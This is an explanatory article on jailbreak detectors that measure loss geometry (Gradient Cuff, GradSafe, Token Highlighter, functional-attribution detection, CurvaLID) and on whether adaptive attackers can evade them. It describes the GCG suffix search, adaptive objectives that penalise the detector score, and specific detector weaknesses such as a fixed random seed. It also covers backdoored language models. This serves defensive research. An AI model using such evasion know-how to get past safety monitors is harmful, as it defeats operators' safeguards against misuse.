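# Can jailbreak detectors based on local loss geometry withstand attackers who know them?

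## What the detectors claim, and what it means for an attacker to know them

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A jailbreak detector is a program that flags suspicious prompts so that the operator can block them. Some detectors judge a prompt's wording or have a second model judge the prompt. Since 2024 researchers have also built detectors based on how the protected model's behaviour changes when the prompt, or the model itself, is slightly altered. Their developers report that the behaviour tends to change more for a jailbreak than for an ordinary prompt. They measured this mostly on jailbreaks whose makers had no reason to hide the difference. Researchers disagree about whether it would persist if attackers knew of the detector and optimized against it.

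### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents it. The model uses the embeddings of the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can get different replies, and a model may refuse a harmful request several times and then answer it.

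*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2025) describes two phases in training such a model. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. In alignment, developers train it further on examples of desired replies and on human preferences, which teaches it to refuse unsafe requests. Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer, but the model can usually still produce one. A jailbreak raises that probability again. People write some jailbreaks by hand, for instance by presenting the request as part of a role-play, and use programs to search for others.

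### Loss, slope and curvature

A loss is a number measuring how far a model's output is from a stated target. When the target is a particular reply, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that reply. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The target can be a compliant answer or a refusal, so the designer of a detector has to choose which loss to use. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses the refusal loss, which it defines as the probability that the model does not refuse a prompt. A refusal loss near 1 therefore means that the model almost always complies.

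Loss geometry is how the loss changes near a point. The gradient collects the slopes in all directions, and its length (the gradient norm) measures how steep the loss is there. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. Suppose an experimenter takes two prompts that the model answers, moves each by 0.1 in some direction and then by 0.1 in the opposite direction, and records the refusal loss each time. The figures below are illustrative.

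| | Loss at −0.1 | Loss at the prompt | Loss at +0.1 | Slope towards +0.1 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Jailbreak | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −4 | −70 |

The slope is the change in loss divided by the step, so for the jailbreak it is (0.50 − 0.90) / 0.1 = −4. The curvature is the sum of the two outer values minus twice the middle one, divided by the square of the step, which gives (0.60 + 0.50 − 1.80) / 0.01 = −70. The model answers both prompts when they are unperturbed. After a small perturbation, it still answers the harmless prompt but refuses the jailbreak about half the time.

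Measurements on a real model have roughly this shape. Chen plots the refusal loss of Vicuna-7B, an open model derived from Llama 2, around 100 ordinary chat prompts and 100 jailbreaks while adding random noise to their embeddings. Around the ordinary prompts, the loss stays flat and close to 1. Around the jailbreaks, it peaks at the undisturbed prompt and falls quickly as noise is added. A geometry-based detector uses this contrast to flag inputs. The plots show averages, however, so the loss around some individual jailbreaks could be quite flat. All 100 jailbreaks also came from one static attack, meaning an attack made without regard to the detector, so nobody had tried to flatten the loss around them.

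### What counts as near a prompt

"Near" can mean three different things in this literature, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

In embedding space, a neighbour of a prompt is the prompt's list of token embeddings with small changes to the numbers. *Gradient Cuff*, for example, adds the same random vector to every token's embedding. The result normally corresponds to no text, so only someone who runs the model can feed it in.

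Among texts, a neighbour is a prompt that differs by a few tokens. An attacker who has to submit text can move only by swapping tokens, and each swap replaces one list of numbers with another that may be far from it. The attacker can therefore reach only separate points in the continuous space where the detector measures slopes.

Detectors that work in parameter space keep the prompt fixed and measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the model's weights. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a prompt with the compliant reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to selected weights. It then compares the direction of that gradient, but not its steepness, with the direction obtained from known unsafe prompts.

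In the simplest case, shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights. If a model only multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising the input by a tenth (2 × 3.3) gives the same 6.6 as raising the weight by a tenth (2.2 × 3). In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) start from this identity and show how far it extends to real networks, whose layers are not linear. They prove that a loss that is flat in the weights stays stable only within a limited neighbourhood of the input. Their experiments use images, but the warning is general. Two detectors can disagree about whether a prompt is stable if one tests changes to the input and the other tests changes to the weights.

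The geometry of representations is a different subject from loss geometry, although the two share some vocabulary. A representation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at some intermediate layer, and one can measure distances and angles between these lists without computing any loss. *CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detects adversarial prompts partly by a "curvature" that depends on the angle between the vectors of successive words and on the lengths of those vectors. The vectors come from a small separate network, so the measurement doesn't involve the protected model. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks which harmless prompts lie closest to a given prompt from layer to layer of the protected model. Attacks on such detectors are evidence about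 loss-geometry detectors only by analogy.

### How GCG searches for a jailbreak

Many evaluations of jailbreak detectors use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged, appends a suffix of arbitrary tokens, and repeatedly improves the suffix.

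1. The attacker fixes a target reply, which is the opening of an answer that agrees to the request and restates it. The loss is the negative log probability of this opening. Zou and colleagues reason that a model which has begun by agreeing will probably continue with the content. The restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise score well by changing the subject to something harmless.
2. For each position in the suffix, the algorithm computes a gradient over all possible tokens. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would fall if that token stood there. The algorithm keeps a shortlist of the most promising.
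3. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, and a whole-token jump often goes beyond the range where that is accurate. The algorithm therefore draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and begins again.

GCG's search takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports 500 rounds of 512 trials for a suffix of only 20 tokens, or 256,000 runs of the model. The search is effective against models without a detector, and Zou and colleagues used it to elicit 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. It takes no account of detectors, so in this plain form GCG is a static attack.

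### What the attacker knows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) sort attackers of image detectors by what they know about the detector. Nasr and colleagues sort attackers of language models by their level of access. For jailbreak detectors, the two schemes combine into three levels.

An attacker with no knowledge of the detector optimizes against the model alone. An attacker with only query access can send prompts and see the text of the replies, sometimes with the probabilities behind it. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and gradients and the detector's settings. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but doesn't have the trained detector itself. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes the attack also works on the original. This intermediate case barely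 applies to a detector like *Gradient Cuff*, which is a calculation on the protected model's own outputs and has no separate network to keep private. If the model's weights are public, the attacker lacks only the threshold and the random directions that the detector draws for each prompt.

Security research routinely assumes that the attacker knows the design, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies it to machine learning, on the grounds that it is unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker can only send queries. A defence may still keep some secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution. A detector's random directions are a secret of this kind. The assumption also saves work, because a defence that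 withstands white-box attackers withstands weaker ones, but not necessarily vice versa.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that the standard is hard to meet because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does. Nasr and colleagues are just as strict about computing power, and hold that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours should not count as secure merely because the attack takes that much computation. Most people who attack a commercial chatbot see only its replies, so this standard is better suited to measuring the strength of a defence than to describing the typical attacker.

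### The adaptive objective

An adaptive attack is one that its maker designs with knowledge of the detector and aims at both success and evasion. For an attacker who optimizes a suffix *s*, most such attacks have the same general form:

minimize over *s*: jailbreak loss(*s*) + λ × detector score(*s*)

The jailbreak loss can be the one from GCG. The detector score is the number the detector compares with its threshold, such as a gradient norm, or a smoother substitute for that number. The weight λ sets how much the detector score counts relative to the jailbreak loss. At λ = 0 the attack is plain GCG. With a very large λ, the search finds suffixes that pass the detector but don't stop the model from refusing. Zhang and colleagues write the weights as 1 − λ and λ, which is the same objective on a different scale.

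Much depends on how the attacker defines the second term. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) regard the choice of loss function as the key component of any adaptive attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They require the loss to be consistent, meaning that a better value must indicate a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a perfect optimizer may return an attack that fails. Carlini and Wagner add that if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no fixed weight will balance its parts. The attacker gains nothing by pushing the detector score far below the threshold, so it makes sense to let the penalty drop to zero once the score is low enough.

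A geometry-based detector adds a complication for the attacker because its score is itself a slope. To reduce the score by following gradients, the attacker needs to know how the slope changes, which is curvature. Calculating curvature takes more computation and may give a noisy signal.

A failed adaptive attack is hard to interpret, because the detector may be strong or the attack's objective may have been poor. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious loss function often made a detector seem much more robust than it was. Nasr and colleagues tuned and scaled their attacks against 12 language-model defences and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success near zero.

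### Counting success

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. A detector that flagged everything would have a perfect true positive rate but be useless, so the two rates should be reported together. Researchers usually use harmless prompts to choose a threshold that gives a fixed false positive rate, often 5 percent, and then report the true positive rate at that threshold.

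Neither rate measures whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the model comply, and it depends on how the evaluation judges compliance. Some evaluations search the reply for stock refusal phrases. Chen notes that this can miss a jailbreak in which the model apologizes and then answers anyway. Other evaluations use a second model as the judge, which introduces that model's biases.

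The number that matters most for an adaptive attack is the evasion success rate, the share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape the detector. Zhang and colleagues compute it as

evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − true positive rate)

In one of their tests, against a detector that reads hidden states in Llama 2, the attack success rate was 0.81 and the evasion success rate was 0.78. The detector's true positive rate must have been about 0.04, since 0.81 × 0.96 ≈ 0.78.

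The formula is exact only if the true positive rate is measured on successful jailbreaks alone. If 80 of 100 attempts jailbreak the model and a detector flags 70 of the 100, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. But if those 70 include all 20 failed attempts, the detector caught only 50 of the 80 successful ones, so 30 got through and the real rate is 0.30. Failed attempts may well be easier to flag than successful ones, for example when a detector counts every prompt the model refuses by itself as flagged. The formula then makes the defence look better than it is.

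### Three views

Researchers hold three broad views on whether geometry-based detectors can withstand attackers who know them. Some expect the detectors to be broken, because an attacker can add any score a detector uses to the attack's objective and minimize it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors of manipulated images. Others think the detectors can withstand these attackers, because the steepness they measure may be part of what makes a jailbreak work, so an attacker who flattens the loss also weakens the attack. Others think a detector can be robust only if the model is, because a detector that reads its signal from the model's own loss inherits the model's weaknesses, so the model itself has to learn to withstand attacks.

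## How the detectors measure the loss around a prompt

Whether an attacker can lower a detector's score without making the jailbreak fail depends on what the score measures. *Gradient Cuff* measures how a loss changes with the prompt's embeddings, and *GradSafe* measures how a loss changes with the model's weights. Some more recent methods use gradients to find the most influential tokens in a prompt, while others perturb the weights and check which losses change together.

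### Sampling replies

Hu, Chen and Ho released *Gradient Cuff* in March 2024. To estimate the refusal loss of a prompt, the detector has the protected model write N replies and searches each one for stock phrases such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize". The estimate is

refusal loss ≈ 1 − (number of replies with a refusal phrase) / N

In the main experiments N is 10, so the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The phrase search is crude because it counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of the phrases, and counts every other reply as compliance, even if it is nonsense.

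If the estimate is below 0.5, the detector rejects the prompt. This sampling step doesn't use geometry and only rejects prompts that the model mostly refuses anyway, but it helps against an attacker who resends the same prompt until the model answers. Suppose a model answers a certain jailbreak one time in five. Without a defence, the attacker gets an answer after about five attempts. With the sampling step, the prompt passes this step only if at least five of ten replies are compliant, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening on each attempt.

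### Adding noise

Prompts that pass the sampling step go on to a noise step, which estimates how steep the refusal loss is. The detector uses a zeroth-order estimate, which requires only values of the loss at nearby points. It cannot compute the slope exactly because the loss depends on searching sampled text for phrases, and that search has no derivative.

1. The detector draws P random vectors, with P = 10 in the main experiments. Each has as many entries as a token embedding (4,096 in Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B), and each entry comes from a standard normal distribution.
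2. It multiplies each vector by a noise scale μ of 0.02 and adds the result to every token embedding in the prompt. This gives ten noisy copies of the prompt.
3. The model writes ten replies to each noisy copy, and the detector estimates the copy's refusal loss as before.
4. For each copy, the detector takes the change in refusal loss relative to the original prompt, divides it by μ and multiplies the random vector by the result. It combines the ten vectors into an estimated gradient.
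5. If the length of this gradient exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the prompt.

Adding the same vector to every token is a simplification. Hu and colleagues represent a prompt by the average of its token embeddings, and adding a vector to every token shifts the average by that same vector. The detector therefore explores only 4,096 dimensions, however long the prompt is. A 50-token prompt has 204,800 embedding numbers, and nearly all the ways of changing them move the tokens differently. The noise step doesn't test any of these changes, so it could miss steepness in the loss that appears only when a single token moves.

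The step is also not very small. A vector of 4,096 standard normal entries has a length of about √4096 = 64, so each noisy copy lies about 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 away from the original. The detector measures the change in loss over that distance, which can differ from the slope at the prompt itself.

Hu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as N and P grow, provided that the true loss is smooth. The proof gives little assurance at the settings they use, where one term in the error bound is at least √(9 × 4096 / 10), or about 61, times the length of the true gradient. Ten directions are too few to locate a gradient in 4,096 dimensions. The detector can still work, because it only needs a number that tends to be larger for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts, not the gradient's direction.

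### What the gradient norm counts

If the model always answers a jailbreak but always refuses one of its noisy copies, the refusal loss falls from 1 to 0. Dividing the change by 0.02 gives −50, and multiplying that by a random vector of length 64 gives a vector of length 3,200.

If all ten copies flip, there are ten such vectors. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem their sum has a length of about 3,200 × √10, or 10,119. Their average is a tenth as long, at 3,200 / √10, or about 1,012.

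The equation in *Gradient Cuff* omits the division by ten, but the published results fit the average. For GCG prompts on Llama 2, Hu and colleagues report a gradient norm of 1013.24 at both the median and the 75th percentile. An ordinary slope would be unlikely to take exactly the same value for so many prompts, but a count that had reached its maximum would do so if the random vectors were the same each time. The repetition probably comes from the fixed random seed, 13 by default, listed in the instructions for their released code. The seed makes experiments reproducible, but an operator who kept a known seed in deployment could make the noise predictable to an attacker.

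For partial flips, the same reasoning gives

gradient norm ≈ 320 × √(sum of the squared changes in refusal loss over the ten copies)

| Change among the ten noisy copies | Approximate gradient norm |
|---|---|
| One copy changes by 0.4 | 128 |
| One copy changes by 0.5 | 160 |
| One copy flips fully | 320 |
| Two copies flip fully | 453 |
| Five copies flip fully | 716 |
| All ten copies flip fully | 1,012 |

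*Gradient Cuff* sets its threshold at 429.33 for Llama 2 and 131.19 for Vicuna. The detector therefore rejects a prompt on Llama 2 when about two of the ten noisy copies flip, and on Vicuna when just one copy half-flips. The median GCG prompt on Vicuna has a norm of 875.83, which corresponds to between seven and eight full flips and is far above the threshold.

By these figures, a jailbreak passes on Llama 2 if noise flips no more than one of its copies, assuming that each copy either flips fully or doesn't change. If the copies flip independently and each has a 50 percent chance of flipping, the jailbreak passes about 1 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance it passes 38 percent of the time, and with a 10 percent chance 74 percent.

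Because the formula squares the changes, noise that makes the model more willing to answer raises the score as much as noise that makes it refuse. Random variation in the replies raises the score too. Suppose the model complies with a prompt 90 percent of the time and the noise has no effect, so the loss is flat. Ten replies will sometimes include no refusals and sometimes two or three, and this variation alone produces a gradient norm of around 136. That is slightly above the Vicuna threshold, so the detector catches some prompts there merely because the model's replies to them vary. This matters much less on Llama 2, where the threshold is higher and even a flat prompt that the model answers half the time would typically score about 226.

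Hu and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed number of replies, and their results fit this reading of the score. They began with one noisy copy and sampled five replies each to the original prompt and the copy, then raised the total from ten replies to 40 in two ways. Using seven noisy copies instead of one raised the average true positive rate by 0.137, while keeping one copy and sampling 20 replies per version raised it by only 0.026. Extra replies measure the same copy more precisely but don't give the detector a new copy on which to find a refusal.

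### Setting the threshold

The operator sets the threshold on harmless prompts as usual, but counts the sampling step's rejections toward the total allowed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 5 percent, the detector may reject 50. If the sampling step rejects 12 of them, the noise step may reject 38. The operator ranks the remaining prompts by gradient norm and sets the threshold at the 39th largest, so the noise step rejects only the 38 above it.

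The threshold is higher for Llama 2 because noise makes that model refuse some harmless prompts too, often enough that the detector has to tolerate about one such flip. Vicuna refuses noisy versions of harmless prompts less often, so its test can be stricter.

The harmless prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Hu and colleagues removed prompts flagged as toxic, very short queries, and queries that weren't instructions. The false positive rate therefore covers only ordinary, clearly harmless instructions. The detector could wrongly flag innocent questions about weapons or drugs more often, since the model is already closer to refusing them.

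### Results on static attacks

Hu and colleagues turned 100 harmful requests into jailbreaks with six existing methods: GCG, three other programs that search for or rewrite prompts, translation into other languages, and Base64 encoding. With the threshold set for 5 percent false positives, *Gradient Cuff* had an average true positive rate of 0.883 on Llama 2 and 0.743 on Vicuna. On 100 separate harmless prompts, the measured false positive rates were 0.022 for Llama 2 and 0.034 for Vicuna. They also ran the detector without the noise step to find out what that step contributes.

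| Version of the detector | Llama 2: true positives | Llama 2: false positives | Vicuna: true positives | Vicuna: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling step only | 0.698 | 0.012 | 0.296 | 0.008 |
| Both steps, threshold set for 1% | 0.797 | 0.012 | 0.536 | 0.010 |
| Both steps, threshold set for 5% | 0.883 | 0.022 | 0.743 | 0.034 |

Loss geometry accounts for the difference between the first and last rows, which is 0.185 on Llama 2 and 0.447 on Vicuna. Most of the high rate on Llama 2 comes from the model's tendency to refuse. Vicuna has weaker safety training, and most of its rate comes from the noise step.

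The true positive rates also include refusals that the detector didn't cause. When a prompt passes both steps, the model writes one more reply, and Hu and colleagues count the prompt as caught if that reply contains a refusal phrase. Under this rule, Vicuna has a true positive rate of 0.233 without any defence. The sampling step raises that rate by only about 0.06.

Many of the attacks fail even without a detector. Judged by refusal phrases, 76.7 percent of the attack prompts succeed against undefended Vicuna, but when Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies, the figure was 46.4 percent. *Gradient Cuff* reduced it to 13.0 percent. On Llama 2, the GPT-4 figure was 16.2 percent without the defence and 2.8 percent with it. By this stricter measure, the detector stopped roughly 72 percent of the successful attacks on Vicuna and 83 percent of those on Llama 2, although few attacks on Llama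 2 had succeeded to begin with.

Other defences provide a comparison for these rates. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, reached 0.732 on Llama 2 and 0.401 on Vicuna. SmoothLLM, which makes random character changes in several copies of a prompt and aggregates the replies, reached 0.763 and 0.413. Like *Gradient Cuff*, it tests whether the model still complies after small changes, but it makes those changes in the text. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, reached 0.760 on Llama 2 and 0.773 on Vicuna with a false positive rate of 0.040. *Gradient Cuff*, which needs no training of its own, was clearly better than Llama Guard 2 on Llama 2 and slightly worse on Vicuna.

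Hu and colleagues also tested two models from other families, Gemma 7B and Qwen2 7B, with Base64 prompts and GCG prompts made for Vicuna. The average refusal rate rose from 0.45 to 0.79 on Gemma and from 0.40 to 0.99 on Qwen2. The contrast in refusal loss evidently extends beyond Llama 2 and its descendants, although all of these models are fairly small and date from 2023 and 2024.

All of these attacks were static. The same paper includes adaptive versions of three of them, and the largest drop, on Vicuna, was from 0.694 to 0.356.

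### Comparing gradients in the weights

*GradSafe* uses training software to calculate the exact gradient of the loss for a fixed reply, "Sure", in one backward pass through the network, so it needs no sampling. The gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the likelihood of "Sure".

Xie and colleagues suggest that making a safety-trained model say "Sure" to an unsafe prompt means undoing its safety training, so the gradients for different unsafe prompts should be similar in the weights that safety training affected most. The detector has to find these weights first.

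The detector uses only two unsafe and two safe reference prompts to choose which parts of the gradient to compare. It divides the gradient of Llama 2 7B into about 2.5 million slices, each a row or column of one of the model's weight matrices. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the gradient of each reference prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The detector keeps a slice if the average similarity of the unsafe prompts exceeds that of the safe prompts by more than 1. This keeps about 12 percent of the rows and 4 percent of the columns, roughly 200,000 slices in total.

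A gap greater than 1 is possible only if the safe prompts' average similarity is negative, since no similarity can exceed 1. In the slices that remain, making "Sure" more likely for a safe prompt therefore tends to push the weights in the opposite direction from making it more likely for an unsafe prompt.

The score of a new prompt is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and the stored unsafe gradients in the selected slices. The detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so making the loss less steep doesn't help an attacker unless the gradient's direction also changes.

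Several experiments suggest that the signal comes from safety training. Xie and colleagues measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe and recall is the true positive rate. A perfect detector scores 1. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, random guessing would score about 0.44. *GradSafe* scored 0.936 with the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.574 with the version that had no safety training. The choice of reply also mattered. The refusal "I'm sorry" scored 0.914, almost as high as "Sure", while the neutral word "I" scored 0.687.

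At a threshold of 0.25, *GradSafe* caught 95 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest with a precision of 0.856. That precision implies 32 false alarms among the 250 safe prompts, a false positive rate of about 13 percent. XSTest is designed to provoke false alarms, so this rate can't be compared with the one for *Gradient Cuff*. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the detector caught 67 percent of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 0.753. Its overall score of 0.755 was higher than the 0.635 of the first Llama Guard, which Meta trained on about 10,000 examples.

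How far these results apply to jailbreaks is less clear. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. The unsafe prompts in XSTest are mostly short, direct requests that a safety-trained model might well refuse without a detector. ToxicChat contains some jailbreaks, but the published results don't include separate scores for them, and no test uses GCG suffixes. The experiments therefore show that weight gradients can reveal an unsafe request, but they provide much less evidence about whether the gradients still reveal it once someone has found a wording that makes "Sure" a likely reply.

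The detector also depends somewhat on its few reference prompts. When Xie and colleagues drew two unsafe references at random from a pool of ten, its score on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten gave 0.932. Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, call *GradSafe*'s threshold brittle. Their method adds the refusal "Sorry" as a second reference reply, and they report that this lowers false positives considerably.

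### Weakening the most influential tokens

The gradient of the loss on a fixed reply can also show which parts of a prompt push the model towards compliance. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses the reply "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It defines the affirmation loss as the negative log probability of this reply given the prompt. It measures a token's influence by the length of the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's embedding, which is how steeply the loss changes when only that embedding moves.

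The method ranks the tokens by influence, selects a fixed share of the most influential ones, and multiplies their embeddings by a number between 0 and 1. For example, if the share is a quarter and the multiplier is one half, a 20-token prompt has its five most influential embeddings halved. The model then responds to the altered prompt, and if the jailbreak depended on those tokens, it will often refuse. Hu and colleagues shrank the embeddings instead of deleting the tokens because earlier work had found that deletion does more damage to answers to harmless prompts.

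*Token Highlighter* isn't strictly a detector. It has no threshold and flags nothing, so it has no true or false positive rate. It alters harmless prompts in the same way as jailbreaks, and a mistake makes the answer worse instead of blocking the prompt. Hu and colleagues report that on Llama 2 and Vicuna it reduced the success of six kinds of jailbreak while the models remained competent on ordinary instructions. Chen, who worked on both *Gradient Cuff* and *Token Highlighter*, compares eight defence settings on Vicuna and finds that these two methods offer the best balance between blocking attacks and keeping answers useful.

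An attacker can't evade the ranking by making the loss less steep everywhere, because some tokens will always be at the top. The attacker would have to spread the influence over many tokens, or shift it to tokens that can be shrunk without harming the jailbreak.

### Watching losses move together

A more recent detector tests whether an input's loss responds to changes in the weights the way the loss on normal inputs does. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, designed it to find outputs that a network produces by an unusual internal process. They test it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and set off by a particular trigger in the input.

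The defender needs a set of trusted inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. The detector samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each set, it records the loss on every trusted input and on the input under test. The correct output for the tested input is unknown, so the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's output. The detector then correlates the losses and flags the tested input if its loss doesn't rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

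The following figures are illustrative.

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Weights 3 | Weights 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Normal input | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Backdoored input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The normal input's losses are higher than the trusted input's and vary more, but they follow the same pattern, while the backdoored input's losses follow a different one. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because backdoored inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. The default score therefore ignores how much the loss changes, which is what *Gradient Cuff* measures, and compares only the pattern.

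Their explanation for why this works relies on curvature. For small changes in the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

covariance ≈ g₁ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g₂

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of curvatures of the trusted loss, and I is the identity matrix. β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low trusted loss, and γ controls how close the samples stay to the trained weights. In a direction with curvature λ, the sampled weights have a variance of 1/(βλ + γ). With β = γ = 1, the variance is 0.01 in a sharp direction with λ = 99 and 1 in a flat direction with λ = 0. The samples therefore spread ten times as far along the flat direction.

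A backdoor that interfered with normal behaviour would be easy to notice. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must therefore use mostly flat directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss. Normal inputs depend more on sharp directions. If one gradient lies entirely in flat directions and the other entirely in sharp ones, the formula gives a covariance of zero. In real networks the separation is only partial, so the correlation is low but not necessarily zero.

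Keenan and colleagues got strong results against backdoors in image models. They used BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored networks, with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the backdoor's success, minus any loss of accuracy on normal images, so that doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. When 5 percent of the training data was poisoned, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method, STRIP. STRIP perturbs the input and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes, so on this benchmark testing the weights worked better than testing the input. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result. With only 0.1 percent poisoned, their advantage shrank, with averages of 0.63 against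 0.59.

The tests on language models used versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with planted backdoors. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The new detector scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. In one setting, the backdoor activated whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new detector scored 0.98 there, while detectors that read hidden states scored between 0.45 and 0.76. In another setting, the training had penalized any visible difference between the hidden states of normal and triggered inputs. The new detector scored 1.00, but that backdoor was built to fool detectors that read hidden states, not detectors that perturb the weights.

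None of the published tests covers jailbreaks. The closest is a small experiment on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong classification. In a plot of the correlations, these images formed clusters separate from the normal images of the same class. The argument from flat directions may not apply to jailbreaks either. A backdoor is a mechanism that someone added to the weights while preserving normal behaviour, but a jailbreak exploits a model that nobody has tampered with and may well use the same mechanisms as an ordinary helpful answer. If so, its loss could be correlated with the loss on trusted examples, and the detector would miss it.

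### Measuring the text instead of the model

*CurvaLID* measures prompts in a separate small network instead of in the protected model. Yung and colleagues train this network to sort harmless prompts by the dataset they came from, then measure how it represents a new prompt.

One measurement is local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside, so the dimension is 2. Yung and colleagues estimate this quantity from the distances between a prompt and its nearest neighbours. It averaged 3.5 for harmless prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones, so the representations around adversarial prompts are much less orderly. The other measurement, the curvature between successive words, was at least 30 percent higher for adversarial prompts.

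A second small network combines these measurements and decides whether to reject the prompt. In a test with 1,200 harmless and 1,319 adversarial prompts, *CurvaLID* correctly identified all the adversarial prompts and 98.4 percent of the harmless ones. But the classifier's training data included adversarial prompts from the same four collections. When Yung and colleagues replaced the classifier with methods that learn only from harmless prompts and flag outliers, accuracy fell to about 90 percent.

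*CurvaLID* gives a prompt the same score whether the protected model would answer it or refuse it, so an attacker gains no direct advantage by flattening the refusal loss around a jailbreak. An attacker could instead try to make the prompt look ordinary to the small network without flattening the loss around it.

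## The view that they will be broken: the record of image detectors

The expectation that attackers will break geometry-based detectors comes from research on adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have proposed many detectors for such images, and Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr and others have been attacking these detectors and related defences since 2017. They argue that testing a detector on existing attacks shows only what those attacks have in common, which later attacks may not share. An attacker who knows the detector can also minimize its score when optimizing an attack.

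An early detector of adversarially altered handwritten digits illustrates the argument. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the images in a collection vary along them. The altered digits had unusually large weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which mostly made up those patterns. In MNIST, the dataset of digits, each digit sits in the middle of a larger frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, but the usual attacks changed them slightly. An attack that left the weights on the last patterns unchanged evaded the detector. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, altered and ordinary images did not differ in this way.

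Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, give a more general reason for such failures. Many detectors rely on a subtle property that isn't necessary for accurate classification, so an attacker can imitate that property and still make the classifier give the wrong label. By the same reasoning, attackers should be able to remove a steep refusal loss if it is only a by-product of how programs like GCG search.

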